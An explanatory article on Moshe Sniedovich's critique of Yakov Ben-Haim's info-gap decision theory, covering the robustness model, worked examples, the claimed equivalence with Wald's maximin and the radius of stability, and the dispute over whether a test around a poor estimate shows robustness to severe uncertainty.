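# Sniedovich's critique of info-gap decision theory

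## How info-gap theory measures robustness, and how the dispute began

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when information is too poor to assign trustworthy probabilities to what might happen. Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Technion in Haifa, developed it from earlier work on the reliability of mechanical systems. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, researchers have applied it in fields including engineering design, biological conservation, medicine, finance and homeland security. From 2006, Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research (the mathematics of planning and optimisation) at the University of Melbourne, argued that the theory's central measure was an old idea under a new name and could not do what Ben-Haim had designed it to do.

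An info-gap analysis starts with a best estimate of an unknown quantity and a plan that looks good if the estimate is right. It measures how wrong the estimate can be before the plan's result becomes unacceptable. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim similarly asked how far models in general can err while the outcome is still guaranteed to be acceptable. The more error a plan can tolerate, the more robust it is, and Ben-Haim advises preferring the most robust plan. The "info-gap" is the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to decide well.

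### The parts of the model

For example, a farmer with ten hectares might decide to sow them all with a familiar variety of wheat. This decision is q. The unknown, u, is the yield in tonnes per hectare. The uncertainty space, 𝒰, contains every value that u might take, here any yield from zero upwards. The farmer's estimate of the yield, ũ, is 5 tonnes per hectare. The reward, R(q, u), is the harvest, 10u tonnes. The critical reward, r_c, is the smallest harvest the farmer can accept, say 30 tonnes.

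The model also needs a way to describe error in the estimate without using probabilities. Ben-Haim surrounds the estimate with a family of neighbourhoods, U(α, ũ), one for every α from zero up. The number α, called the horizon of uncertainty, sets the size of the neighbourhood. At α = 0 the neighbourhood contains only the estimate, and as α grows, each neighbourhood contains all the smaller ones. For the farmer, U(α, 5) can be the set of yields between 5 − α and 5 + α, cut off at zero.

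Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, stresses that this arrangement involves two levels of ignorance. The true value within a neighbourhood of a given size is unknown, and so is how large a neighbourhood must be to contain the true value. The model also assigns no likelihoods. A yield of 4.9 is closer to the estimate than a yield of 1, but nothing in the model makes it more probable.

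The robustness of a decision is then

α̂(q, r_c) = max { α ≥ 0 : r_c ≤ min R(q, u) over all u in U(α, ũ) }.

A decision passes at a given α if the lowest reward it gives anywhere in the neighbourhood of size α is at least r_c. The neighbourhood grows as α increases, and the decision's robustness is the largest α at which it still passes.

For the farmer, the lowest yield in U(α, 5) is 5 − α, so the lowest harvest is 10(5 − α), or 50 − 10α tonnes. The farmer needs at least 30 tonnes, so 30 ≤ 50 − 10α, which holds when α is at most 2. The robustness of sowing the familiar wheat is therefore 2 tonnes per hectare, and the farmer gets by as long as the true yield is at least 3 tonnes per hectare. If a decision fails even when the estimate is exactly right, Ben-Haim sets its robustness at zero.

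The unknown u can be a function rather than a single number. In the lecture notes, Ben-Haim works through the example of a beam that is supported at each end and carries an uncertain load along its length. Here u gives the load at every point of the beam, and a neighbourhood contains every load profile that stays within α of the expected one. The beam fails if the bending moment anywhere exceeds a critical value M_c. For a beam of length L with a constant expected load, the worst case puts the heaviest permitted load everywhere, the moment peaks at the middle, and the robustness is 8M_c/L² minus the expected load. A shorter beam, a stronger beam or a lighter expected load therefore increases the robustness.

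### Robustness curves

The robustness of 2 tonnes per hectare depends on the farmer's demand for 30 tonnes. At a demand of 40 tonnes the robustness drops to 1, and at 50 it is zero. Plotting robustness against the critical reward, which here is the farmer's demand, gives a robustness curve that never rises as the demand becomes stricter.

Ben-Haim emphasizes the point where the curve reaches zero. The farmer's best prediction is a harvest of 50 tonnes, so a plan that needs all 50 fails if the yield falls even slightly short. For this reason, Ben-Haim argues against choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome. He recommends that the decision maker *satisfice* instead, a term he takes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. The decision maker settles on a result that is good enough, then chooses the decision that can tolerate the largest error and still achieve it. Ben-Haim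 calls this procedure robust-satisficing.

Suppose the farmer could also sow a new variety, with an estimated yield of 7 tonnes per hectare. Few people have grown it, and the farmer judges that the estimate could miss by three times as much, so its neighbourhoods run from 7 − 3α to 7 + 3α. The same calculation for both varieties gives these figures:

| Harvest required (tonnes) | Robustness, familiar variety | Robustness, new variety |
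|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.33 |

The two curves cross at 40 tonnes. A farmer who needs less than that should stay with the familiar seed, and one who needs more should take a chance on the new one. Ben-Haim uses the term "innovation dilemma" for a choice between a modest option that people understand and a promising one that they do not. His lecture notes include a version with two investment portfolios whose curves also cross. He says there that the theory does not single out one rational decision, because the ranking depends on the demand, which the decision maker sets.

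Info-gap theory has a second measure, opportuneness, the smallest error in the estimate at which a hoped-for windfall becomes possible. The dispute has mostly been about robustness.

### Severe uncertainty and Wald's maximin rule

Decision theory textbooks sort problems by how much the decision maker knows about the state of the world. The decision maker knows the state itself under certainty, the probability of each state under risk, and only a set containing the true state under strict uncertainty. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, used "severe" and "strict" interchangeably. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* uses a third label, Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

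In this dispute, severe uncertainty means a vast and often unbounded range of possible values, a poor estimate, and no probabilities or likelihoods. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Managing innovation dilemmas*, wrote that people facing such uncertainty do not know how wrong their present understanding is, and that there is no known worst case. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, gave much the same account of what makes the uncertainty in Ben-Haim's model severe, and added that the estimate may be no better than a wild guess. Ben-Haim and Sniedovich disagree about what an analyst can usefully do under these conditions.

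One well-known answer is older than info-gap theory by about sixty years. The mathematician Abraham Wald, in work published between 1939 and 1950, applied the maximin rule to decisions under uncertainty: rank the decisions by their worst outcomes, and choose the one whose worst outcome is best. If f(d, s) is the reward from decision d when the state of the world is s, the rule looks for

max over d of ( min over s of f(d, s) ).

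The inner minimum is the reward a decision yields in the state that is worst for it, so the decision guarantees at least that much. The outer maximum selects the decision with the highest guarantee.

Sniedovich illustrated the rule with four envelopes left on a doorstep. The finder may open one and keep the money, and the other three self-destruct. Each envelope has a list of the amounts it may contain, and the finder has no other information. Sniedovich compared Wald's rule with one that goes back to Laplace. Under Laplace's rule, if there is no reason to think any amount more likely than another, the finder treats them all as equally likely and takes the average. Sniedovich printed two different lists for envelope E2. The shorter one, which he used to calculate his results, is shown below.

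| Envelope | Possible amounts (Australian dollars) | Worst amount (Wald) | Average amount (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 10, 20, 300, 786 | 10 | 279 |
| E2 | 2, 10,234, 4,000,000 | 2 | about 1,336,745 |
| E3 | 201, 202 | 201 | 201.50 |
| E4 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Wald's maximin rule selects E3 and Laplace's selects E2. The longer list for E2 leads to the same two choices. Many people would surely open E2 and risk going home with two dollars, and Sniedovich did not present maximin as a description of how people behave. He called it extremely conservative and warned that it can lead to very costly over-protection. Laplace's rule needs a set of states over which equal probabilities make sense, and some sets don't allow this. For example, no uniform distribution exists over the whole number line.

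Maximin's caution matters a great deal when the range of possible values is vast. Crop failure is conceivable for both of the farmer's varieties, so each has a worst harvest of zero over the whole of 𝒰, and Wald's rule applied to the harvest cannot separate them. Info-gap robustness can separate them because the analyst does not have to specify how bad things might get. Ben-Haim made a related point in 2012, when he wrote that a worst-case analysis over everything consistent with the laws of science may be too conservative to be useful.

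### What Ben-Haim claimed for the theory

Ben-Haim set out the general theory in two books, both subtitled *Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*. The publisher described the first, *Information Gap Decision Theory* (2001), as offering "a distinctive new theory" and listed applications from project management to medical decisions. The second edition, *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2006), added examples from conservation, economic policy and preparedness against terrorism, and a theorem on when robust-satisficing is more likely to succeed than direct optimisation with uncertain models.

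The claim Sniedovich attacked appears in the opening pages of the 2006 edition, where Ben-Haim wrote that info-gap decision theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under ...". He said the difference was that it treats uncertainty as an information gap rather than as a probability. Later in the book he described its differences from classical approaches as "real and deep". This is a fair contrast with methods that rely on probabilities, since the neighbourhoods contain none. But Wald's rule does not use probabilities either, and Sniedovich reported that neither book mentioned it.

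### The campaign

Sniedovich first encountered the theory in October 2003, at a seminar he was invited to. For three years he criticised it only in conversations over coffee, as he recalls on his website *Info-Gap Decision Theory Campaign* (2021). He went public on 1 December 2006 with a talk at an operations research meeting in Melbourne. At the end of that month he posted a long report, *What's Wrong with Info-Gap? An Operations Research Perspective*, and several short papers, and began a campaign to contain the theory's spread in Australia. He said he did this because more and more senior researchers around him were promoting the theory, and he worried especially about doctoral students who were building their work on it.

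His first peer-reviewed critique, the paper with the four envelopes, followed in 2007. In it, Sniedovich argues that the theory is not new, because info-gap robustness is a special case of Wald's maximin. He also argues that the theory does not deal with severe uncertainty, because its test of robustness is too local, working outwards from a single estimate that may be badly wrong. He has pressed both charges ever since. Ben-Haim had replied in writing to one of Sniedovich's papers by April 2007, and that year he attended two of the lectures in which Sniedovich set out his objections.

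More papers followed over the next seven years, in journals of finance, operations research, risk analysis and ecology. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich extended the charge about novelty, arguing that the measure was also identical to the "radius of stability", which mathematicians and engineers had used since the 1960s to study small disturbances. The October 2012 issue of *Risk Analysis* carried consecutive articles by the two men, and Ben-Haim called Sniedovich's discussion "tendentious" in his. Sniedovich's own language was rougher. He routinely calls info-gap "voodoo decision theory" on his website, and he readily agrees that his criticism is harsh.

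Sniedovich had meant to end the campaign by January 2012, but he extended it by two years and expanded it to include the United Kingdom. His last paper of that period appeared in *Ecological Applications* in 2014. According to the IF-IG Center, the fact-checking website he later founded, the campaign was essentially dormant after that. He resumed it because of a chapter by Ben-Haim in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an open-access collection published in 2019. Sniedovich took the editors' inclusion of info-gap theory as a sign that specialists in the field still thought it suitable for problems of deep uncertainty. He announced the campaign's return in December 2021, and in January 2022 he posted a long review of the chapter that repeated both charges. Ben-Haim still teaches the theory, and Technion's *Tufts Workshop 2025* offers notes for six lectures on it.

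## Is info-gap robustness a form of maximin?

Sniedovich bases his charge that info-gap robustness is nothing new on a proof of about a page. He posted a first version on 31 December 2006 and published it as Theorem 1 of his 2007 paper. Ben-Haim still denies that his theory is a maximin theory, but Sniedovich (2011) says in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that Ben-Haim does not dispute the proof. Their positions are easier to reconcile than the tone of the dispute suggests, because they use "maximin" to mean different things.

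### The proof

The obvious way to apply Wald's rule to the farmer is to make the varieties of wheat the decisions, the yields the states and the harvest the payoff. Sniedovich instead makes each decision a pair, (q, α), of a plan and a horizon of uncertainty. In effect, the farmer chooses both a variety and a value of α, and claims that the variety will bring in 30 tonnes even if the estimate is wrong by α.

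Decision theorists often picture uncertainty as an opponent, Nature, who sees the decision and then picks the state that is worst for it. Here Nature may pick any u in U(α, ũ), the neighbourhood whose size the farmer has just named. If the plan still delivers r_c at that u, the payoff is α. If it doesn't, the payoff is zero. The maximin problem is then

max over (q, α) of ( min over u in U(α, ũ) of φ(q, α, u) ),

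where φ(q, α, u) = α if R(q, u) ≥ r_c, and 0 otherwise.

In the inner minimum, the plan and α are fixed, so Nature's choice of u affects only whether the plan meets the requirement. A single failing value of u makes the worst payoff zero. The worst payoff is therefore α if the lowest reward in the neighbourhood is at least r_c, and zero otherwise. Ben-Haim uses the same pass-or-fail test to define robustness.

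Now hold the plan fixed and let α grow. Because the neighbourhoods are nested, a plan that fails at one horizon also fails at every larger one. The worst payoff therefore rises in step with α until it reaches the plan's robustness, and beyond that point it is zero. For the familiar wheat and a requirement of 30 tonnes, the figures are:

| Horizon claimed (α) | Lowest harvest (tonnes) | Worst payoff |
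|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 |

The largest α the farmer can claim for the familiar wheat is 2, which is its info-gap robustness. For the new variety, the largest is 1.33. The outer maximum therefore selects the familiar wheat, as an info-gap analysis does. The same argument applies to any set of plans, so maximin over pairs always gives each plan its robustness α̂ and selects the plan with the largest one.

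In Wald's basic formula every decision faces the same set of states, whereas here the set depends on α. Sniedovich regards this as a technicality, because an analyst can adjust the payoff instead. For example, Nature could be allowed to choose from all of 𝒰 if the payoff were α at every point outside U(α, ũ), because it would then have no reason to leave the neighbourhood. A second version of the proof, in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (Sniedovich, 2008), replaces the payoff of zero with minus infinity, which rules out failing pairs altogether.

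Maximin can also be written without an explicit minimum. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a page on one of Sniedovich's websites, gives such a form for problems where the concern is violating a constraint. The decision maker maximises f(d) on condition that d satisfies the constraint in every state, and Nature tries to find a state in which it does not. If f(d) is α and the constraint is R(q, u) ≥ r_c, this is almost exactly the definition of info-gap robustness.

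Calling something an instance of maximin can mean very little, because any ordinary maximisation problem becomes one if the analyst adds a set of states that have no effect on the payoff. The info-gap case is more substantial because Ben-Haim's own formula already contains a minimum over u, which finds the worst reward in each neighbourhood, so Sniedovich did not have to add a worst case.

### The radius of stability

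Maximin is a very broad family of models. One member is the radius of stability, which is the radius of the largest ball around a nominal point within which a system keeps meeting a stated condition. Sniedovich identified info-gap robustness with the radius of stability in 2010.

The idea of a stability radius appeared in several fields. Sniedovich collected early uses of the term, including von Hoerner's in 1957 for the distance beyond which external forces sweep stars away. In numerical analysis, Milne and Reynolds used it in 1962 for formulas that solve differential equations step by step. Their radius was that of the largest circle around the origin inside which a formula remains stable. Hinrichsen and Pritchard brought stability radii into control theory in the 1980s. Control engineers often measure the same radius as the size of the smallest disturbance that makes a system unstable.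 For the farmer, that is the distance from the estimate down to the nearest ruinous yield.

Sniedovich's *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem* sets the two definitions side by side. The table below adds the maximin version from his proof.

| Info-gap robustness | Radius of stability | Maximin over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision q | System under test | First part of the decision (q, α) |
| Estimate ũ | Nominal point | Centre of Nature's set of choices |
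| Neighbourhood U(α, ũ) | Ball of a given radius | Nature's set of choices |
| R(q, u) ≥ r_c | Stability condition | Condition for a payoff of α |
| Robustness α̂ | Radius of the largest stable ball | Best guaranteed payoff for q |

Info-gap neighbourhoods can be ellipsoids or bands around a curve, as well as balls. If "ball" is read loosely enough to include these shapes, info-gap robustness and the radius of stability have the same definition. Sniedovich complained in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that Ben-Haim's book of that year, *Info-Gap Economics*, never mentions the radius of stability. Ben-Haim has responded in much more detail on maximin.

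### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim (2010) argued in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory* that max-min and robust-satisficing are not identical strategies, because identical strategies would always lead to the same decision and these two sometimes do not.

He uses "max-min" to mean a worst-case analysis with a horizon fixed in advance. The analyst finds the lowest reward each decision could give within that horizon and chooses the decision whose lowest reward is highest. When two robustness curves cross, as they do for the farmer's two varieties, one decision has the better worst case at small horizons and the other at large ones. An analyst who starts from a horizon may then choose differently from one who starts from a required reward.

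Ben-Haim's other argument is that people may know what reward they need while having no idea how wrong their estimate could be. They then cannot choose the horizon that the fixed-horizon analysis requires, but a law, a contract or a break-even point may fix the required reward.

Davidovitch and Ben-Haim (2008), in *Profiling for crime reduction under severely uncertain elasticities*, analyzed a case based on real data. Israel raised the fine for driving through a red light from 400 to 1,000 shekels in December 1996, and earlier researchers had measured how drivers responded. Davidovitch and Ben-Haim asked what share of enforcement should go to drivers aged 17 to 30, who made up 14.5% of drivers and responded more strongly to enforcement than older drivers. The response to a new allocation was uncertain, and they let the possible error grow as the allocation moved away from the one in the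 data.

They compared shares of 20% and 26.8%. At a fixed horizon of 0.4, the 20% share had the better worst case, a rate of 0.050 tickets per driver over 14 quarters. But suppose the police must keep the rate to 0.0485 or below. The 26.8% share then has a robustness of 0.13, against 0.09 for the 20% share, so a robust-satisficer would choose it. They noted that the two methods agree if the required rate equals the best worst-case rate, or if the fixed horizon equals the greatest robustness. A later version appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Is your profiling strategy robust?*

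Ben-Haim also conceded that the max-min strategy can always describe robust-satisficing behaviour. An observer who sees someone choose the more robust decision can suppose that this person believed in a suitable horizon and applied max-min at it. He added that decision makers do not have the observer's freedom to choose a horizon, since they cannot revise their beliefs about it just because the worst case at that horizon is unacceptable.

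Ben-Haim's concession applies only to a fixed horizon, which the observer works out after the choice. Sniedovich's construction requires no belief about such a horizon, because the decision maker chooses α as part of the decision.

### A constructed example

An invented example with two decisions illustrates the disagreement. At horizon α, the worst reward is 10 − 2α from decision 1 and 7 − α from decision 2. Decision 1 looks better if the estimate is right, but as α increases, its worst reward falls twice as fast. The curves cross at α = 3, where both decisions guarantee a reward of 4.

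| Method | Given in advance | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon worst case | α = 4 | 2 | 3 | Decision 2 |
| Info-gap robustness | r_c = 6 | 2 | 1 | Decision 1 |
| Sniedovich's maximin over pairs | r_c = 6 | 2 | 1 | Decision 1 |
| Fixed-horizon worst case | α = 2 | 6 | 5 | Decision 1 |

The fixed-horizon rows give worst rewards. The other two give horizons, because the payoff in Sniedovich's model is itself a horizon.

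As Ben-Haim says, a worst-case analysis at a horizon of 4 and a robustness analysis with a requirement of 6 lead to different decisions. Sniedovich is also right that a maximin model gives the info-gap answer, and this holds for any numbers in the example. The last row illustrates Ben-Haim's concession, since an observer can explain the choice of decision 1 by supposing that the decision maker believes the horizon is 2.

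Which choice is wiser depends on what a reward below 6 means to the decision maker, which neither the theorem nor the syllogism can determine. At a horizon of 4, neither decision can guarantee 6. If anything less than 6 means bankruptcy, a guarantee of 3 is no better than a guarantee of 2, and it makes sense to choose the decision that tolerates the larger error. If every unit of reward matters, the higher guarantee is a good reason to choose decision 2.

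### Sniedovich's rejoinder

Sniedovich answered the red-light study within weeks. He objected that Davidovitch and Ben-Haim had picked one minimax model, found that it differed from info-gap, and concluded that info-gap was not a maximin model at all. He mocked this reasoning with a proof that Australia has no kangaroos, in which one assumes that the search can be confined to downtown Melbourne, finds none there, and concludes that the country has none.

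Sniedovich listed three errors in Davidovitch and Ben-Haim's model: it minimised a loss, whereas info-gap maximises robustness; it fixed α, which info-gap treats as a variable; and it left out the critical loss. The first matters least, because an analyst can turn a loss into a reward by changing its sign. The other two are serious if the aim is to represent info-gap as faithfully as possible, because a model without a critical loss is unlikely to reproduce a method built around one.

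Sniedovich later argued that the right question is whether any instance of Wald's model always yields the same results as info-gap, and he had already given one that does. He is right on this point of logic, because a difference from a single maximin model cannot show that info-gap lies outside the whole family. His argument does not affect Ben-Haim's practical observation that people who already know their horizon and people who know only their requirement may choose differently.

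Ben-Haim also argued that his theory differs from maximin because maximin requires a known worst case, and there is none when the neighbourhoods grow without limit, as they usually do. His 2010 book accepted that a worst case may exist but insisted that nobody can know what it is. Sniedovich answers that the maximin model in the proof takes its minimum only over the neighbourhood that belongs to the pair (q, α), not over the whole of 𝒰, and that Ben-Haim's own definition takes a minimum over the same neighbourhood. The payoff in that model can only be α or zero, so a worst payoff always exists, even where rewards have no lower limit. An unbounded space can also have a worst case, since the sine function, for example, is defined on the entire number line and never falls below −1.

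Wintle and colleagues, who used info-gap in conservation research, wrote that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy" by finding worst outcomes at increasing horizons. Sniedovich criticised this passage in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). The claim is reasonable if maximin means an analysis at a fixed horizon, because a set of robustness curves contains the results of that analysis at every horizon. But if maximin means Wald's general model, info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin.

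### When the two analyses agree

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), who were outside the dispute, identified when the two kinds of analysis agree. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, they asked how many animals customs officials should test in an imported herd. They thanked both Ben-Haim and Sniedovich for discussions.

Their herd has 250 animals, and the unknown is the probability r that any one of them is infected. Testing an animal is expensive, and so is destroying the herd after a positive result, but letting an infected animal through costs far more, 10 million units. The info-gap neighbourhoods are the ranges of r from zero to h, where h corresponds to α. If officials will accept an expected cost of up to 3 million, the most robust choice is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected cost within the limit for any r up to about 0.0015. If the limit is 0.5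 million, the most robust choice is to test 2, and the largest tolerable r falls to about 0.0002.

Troffaes and Gosling compared this with Γ-minimax (gamma-minimax), a rule for cases where the analyst has a set of probability distributions and cannot choose among them. The analyst finds each option's highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then chooses the option for which this loss is lowest. In the herd example, the set for horizon h contains every distribution that puts no weight on values of r above h. Their theorem also covers other sets of distributions, provided the sets are nested.

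Let L*(h) be the lowest worst-case expected loss that any option can guarantee at horizon h. Troffaes and Gosling proved that info-gap and Γ-minimax select the same options under two conditions:

- L*(h) equals the critical loss, so the horizon and the requirement correspond to each other.
- L* is strictly rising just above h, so that any further uncertainty makes the guarantee worse.

They also showed that info-gap and Γ-minimax can rank options differently. If worst-case losses jump at some horizon, the critical loss can fall between the values before and after the jump. In one of their examples, two options then tie on robustness even though one has a lower worst-case loss at every horizon, and they thought any reasonable person would side with Γ-minimax. If worst-case losses stay flat over a range of horizons, two options can tie under Γ-minimax at the chosen horizon even though one stays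 at that loss up to a larger horizon. In that case they preferred the info-gap answer.

They pointed out that this differs from Sniedovich's theorem because they changed neither the variables nor the loss function. They compared info-gap with the kind of fixed-horizon analysis that Ben-Haim had in mind. Their conditions also explain the constructed example, once rewards are read as losses. A requirement of 6 corresponds to a horizon of 2, where both methods select decision 1. A requirement of 3 corresponds to a horizon of 4, where both select decision 2. The methods disagreed earlier only because the example paired a requirement of 6 with a horizon of 4.

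An option is "maximal" if no alternative has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. According to a further theorem, every info-gap solution in a range of horizons is maximal if L* rises throughout that range. In the herd example, varying the horizon recovered all the maximal choices. Troffaes and Gosling concluded that robustness curves could be useful even to analysts who prefer other rules.

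### What the equivalence settles

Sniedovich is right about novelty as far as the mathematics goes. Ben-Haim's robustness measure is a maximin model and a radius of stability, and both ideas are decades older than his books, so his claim of a radical difference is wrong for this part of the theory. In *Response to Burgman and Regan*, Sniedovich (2014) also argued that any gap info-gap might have filled had been filled long before. That is harder to prove with a theorem, because advice built around an old formula can still be new to the people who receive it. Info-gap's advice is to fix a requirement and then compare how much error each plan can tolerate.

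Neither side disputes that the equivalence is useful in practice. Ben-Haim agreed that algorithms for max-min problems can often compute info-gap robustness. Sniedovich pointed users to methods for calculating stability radii and to robust optimisation, the branch of operations research concerned with finding solutions that work under a range of conditions.

That work is still growing. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) includes a method that chooses the solution that can withstand the largest radius of uncertainty while its cost stays close to the nominal optimum, which is very nearly robust-satisficing. *Robustness of Stable Matchings When Attributes and Salience Determine Preferences* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding the largest change in preferences under which a matching between two groups remains stable, meaning that no two members would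 both prefer each other to their current partners.

The equivalence does not show that info-gap is a bad method. Analysts routinely use maximin models and stability radii, and Sniedovich wrote that the flaw he saw in info-gap was not its use of Wald's principle. A user could accept Theorem 1 and still draw robustness curves. Their value depends on how much a decision maker can learn by testing outwards from one estimate, and the proof holds however good or bad that estimate is.

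## Can a test around a poor estimate show robustness to severe uncertainty?

Engineers use a radius of stability to study small disturbances around a value they have reason to trust. Ben-Haim recommends the same measure when the estimate may be badly wrong. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) called this a prime example of an incautious approach to severe uncertainty. Sniedovich's *Risk Analysis 101* describes the article as a short version of a critique prompted by five papers in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

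The argument itself dates from 2007 and runs as follows:

1. Under severe uncertainty, the range of possible values is vast and the estimate is likely to be substantially wrong.
2. Info-gap robustness depends only on how a decision performs around the estimate, out to the nearest value at which it fails.
3. Performance around a poor estimate is a bad guide to performance over the whole range.
4. Therefore, high info-gap robustness is no reason to think that a decision is robust to severe uncertainty.

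Ben-Haim can hardly object to the first premise, because it describes the problems he designed the theory for. Sniedovich supported the second with a theorem. The third is harder to settle because it is true of only some problems.

### Enlarging the uncertainty space

In Theorem 2 of the 2007 paper, Sniedovich proved that enlarging the uncertainty space 𝒰 leaves α̂ unchanged, provided that 𝒰 already contains a neighbourhood slightly larger than U(α̂, ũ). The proof relies on the neighbourhoods being nested. Just beyond α̂, the neighbourhood contains a value at which the decision fails, and every larger neighbourhood contains that value too. Adding more distant values to 𝒰 therefore cannot raise the robustness. It cannot lower it either, because those values lie outside the neighbourhoods in which the decision passes.

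For a farmer who needs 30 tonnes, the familiar wheat has a robustness of 2 whether its lowest conceivable yield is 2.9 tonnes per hectare or zero. Sniedovich concluded that the model ignores the severity of the uncertainty.

The same property lets info-gap robustness distinguish between the farmer's two varieties, which Wald's rule cannot do when applied to the harvest over all of 𝒰. But an analyst who uses info-gap cannot cite the size of 𝒰 as evidence of how much uncertainty the chosen decision can withstand.

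Sniedovich objected to people presenting the results of local analysis as if they covered the full range, not to local analysis itself. To make the local scope explicit, he proposed the notation α̂(q, r_c | ũ), read as the robustness of q in the neighbourhood of ũ.

### Two estimates, two portfolios

Sniedovich illustrated the problem with a simplified version of an investment example from Ben-Haim's 2006 book. An investor divides one unit of money between two assets whose future values, u₁ and u₂, are unknown, and needs a total of at least 10. The neighbourhoods are circles around the estimate (ũ₁, ũ₂). If the investor puts a share d into asset 1, the robustness is

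(dũ₁ + (1 − d)ũ₂ − 10) / √(d² + (1 − d)²).

The numerator is how far the predicted total exceeds the requirement. The denominator is how fast the worst-case total falls as the circle grows, and it is smallest when the investor splits the money evenly.

With an estimate of (16, 14), the most robust portfolio has 3/5 in asset 1 and a robustness of 7.21. With an estimate of (20, 20), it has 1/2 in asset 1 and a robustness of 14.14. Sniedovich asked why the investor should prefer one answer to the other if the estimates are little better than guesses. He also moved the estimate along a line from (10, 20) to (20, 10), and the share of asset 1 in the most robust portfolio rose from 0 to 1.

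The change from 3/5 to 1/2 makes little difference to robustness. At the estimate (16, 14), an even split has a robustness of 7.07, about 2% below the best available. Larger errors in the estimate matter much more. An investor who trusts the estimate (10, 20) puts everything into asset 2, with a robustness of 10. At the estimate (20, 10), the same portfolio has a robustness of zero.

Sniedovich advised repeating the analysis at other points in the range. Ben-Haim (2010) accepted that changing the best guess will usually change the decision, but said that using a best guess does not mean assuming it is correct.

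### "Voodoo decision theory"

Sniedovich's *A Short Second Opinion on Info-Gap Decision Theory* presents the complaint as a diagram in which a wild guess goes into info-gap decision theory and a robust decision comes out. He calls this "voodoo decision theory". It violates the computing rule "garbage in, garbage out".

His other label, "No Man's Land", refers to the part of the uncertainty space that has no effect on the analysis. In his picture, the estimate is a tiny white dot inside a black patch, and the grey area around the patch is No Man's Land. When the space is unbounded, the grey area is also unbounded.

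Sniedovich also put the objection as a dilemma. If data and experience justify the estimate, testing outwards from it makes sense, but then the uncertainty is not severe. If the uncertainty is severe, the estimate is too poor to build the analysis on. Ben-Haim cannot easily argue that the estimate is good, because he has written that people who understand a system well do not need info-gap theory and can use probabilities or even a deterministic model.

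However, the dilemma leaves out the many estimates that are neither well supported nor wild guesses. A planner may distrust a forecast of 50 and still have good reason to rule out 5,000.

### A constructed example

An invented example shows how badly a test around a poor estimate can mislead. Suppose that u lies between 0 and 100 and the estimate is 50. Decision A succeeds only if u is between 40 and 60, while decision B fails only if u is between 55 and 56.

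The nearest failure is 10 away from the estimate for A and 5 away for B, so an info-gap analysis prefers A. Yet B succeeds over 99% of the range and A over only 20%. Moving the estimate changes the ranking:

| Estimate (ũ) | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 35 | B |
| 45 | 5 | 10 | B |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | A |
| 57 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 80 | 0 | 24 | B |

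A ranks first only if the estimate lies between 47.5 and 58. An analyst who started from 47 instead of 50 would have chosen B.

Sniedovich drew a similar pair of decisions in his second opinion. The more robust one met its requirement only in a small interval around the estimate, while the other met it almost everywhere. In both examples, the less robust decision fails in a narrow band near the estimate and works again beyond it, but the info-gap calculation stops at the near edge of the band.

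### When a poor estimate does no harm

Many decisions have no such band. Suppose decision C fails only when u is above 70, and decision D fails only when u is above 60. At an estimate of 50, their robustness is 20 and 10. At an estimate of 30, it is 40 and 30. C is ahead by 10 for every estimate below 60, so even a very poor estimate gives the right ranking. C is the better choice because it succeeds wherever D does, and also when u is between 60 and 70.

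Ben-Haim's loaded beam is an example when the expected load is constant. An engineer comparing two beams subtracts the same expected load from what each can carry, so a bad forecast shifts both results by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The third premise of Sniedovich's argument therefore doesn't hold for every problem, and whether it holds for a particular one depends on which values of the uncertain quantity cause failure.

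These cases are also awkward for info-gap theory, because an engineer who knows each beam's breaking load can rank the beams without any estimate. Sniedovich made this complaint in *Review # 30* (2011) about a paper by leading info-gap researchers, saying that anyone could solve its robustness problem by inspection. The engineer can still use the estimate to work out how much margin each beam has, which matters when deciding whether even the better beam is good enough.

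### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim has argued that the analysis is not local because an info-gap model is a family of neighbourhoods, which usually expand without limit. Sniedovich answered that the results are the same however large the uncertainty space is. Theorem 2 supports him, because even if the family is endless, A's score does not depend on anything beyond the failures at 40 and 60. One benefit of having no preset limit is that a local test can cover a large region, since a decision that can withstand an enormous error will have enormous robustness.

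Another of his replies is that the analysis measures how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. This is correct, and the measurement is valid even if the estimate is terrible. Decision A is guaranteed to succeed if the estimate is off by no more than 10. The problem is using these guarantees to rank decisions, because B has a weaker guarantee than A but also succeeds at many values that neither guarantee covers.

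In a 2012 *Risk Analysis* article, Ben-Haim wrote that the "voodoo" and "No Man's Land" criticisms missed the point. He argued that the analyst may have confidence in a decision over a wide range of errors if its robustness is large, but only "locally", near the models, if its robustness is small. He concluded that starting from the analyst's models does not make info-gap a local theory.

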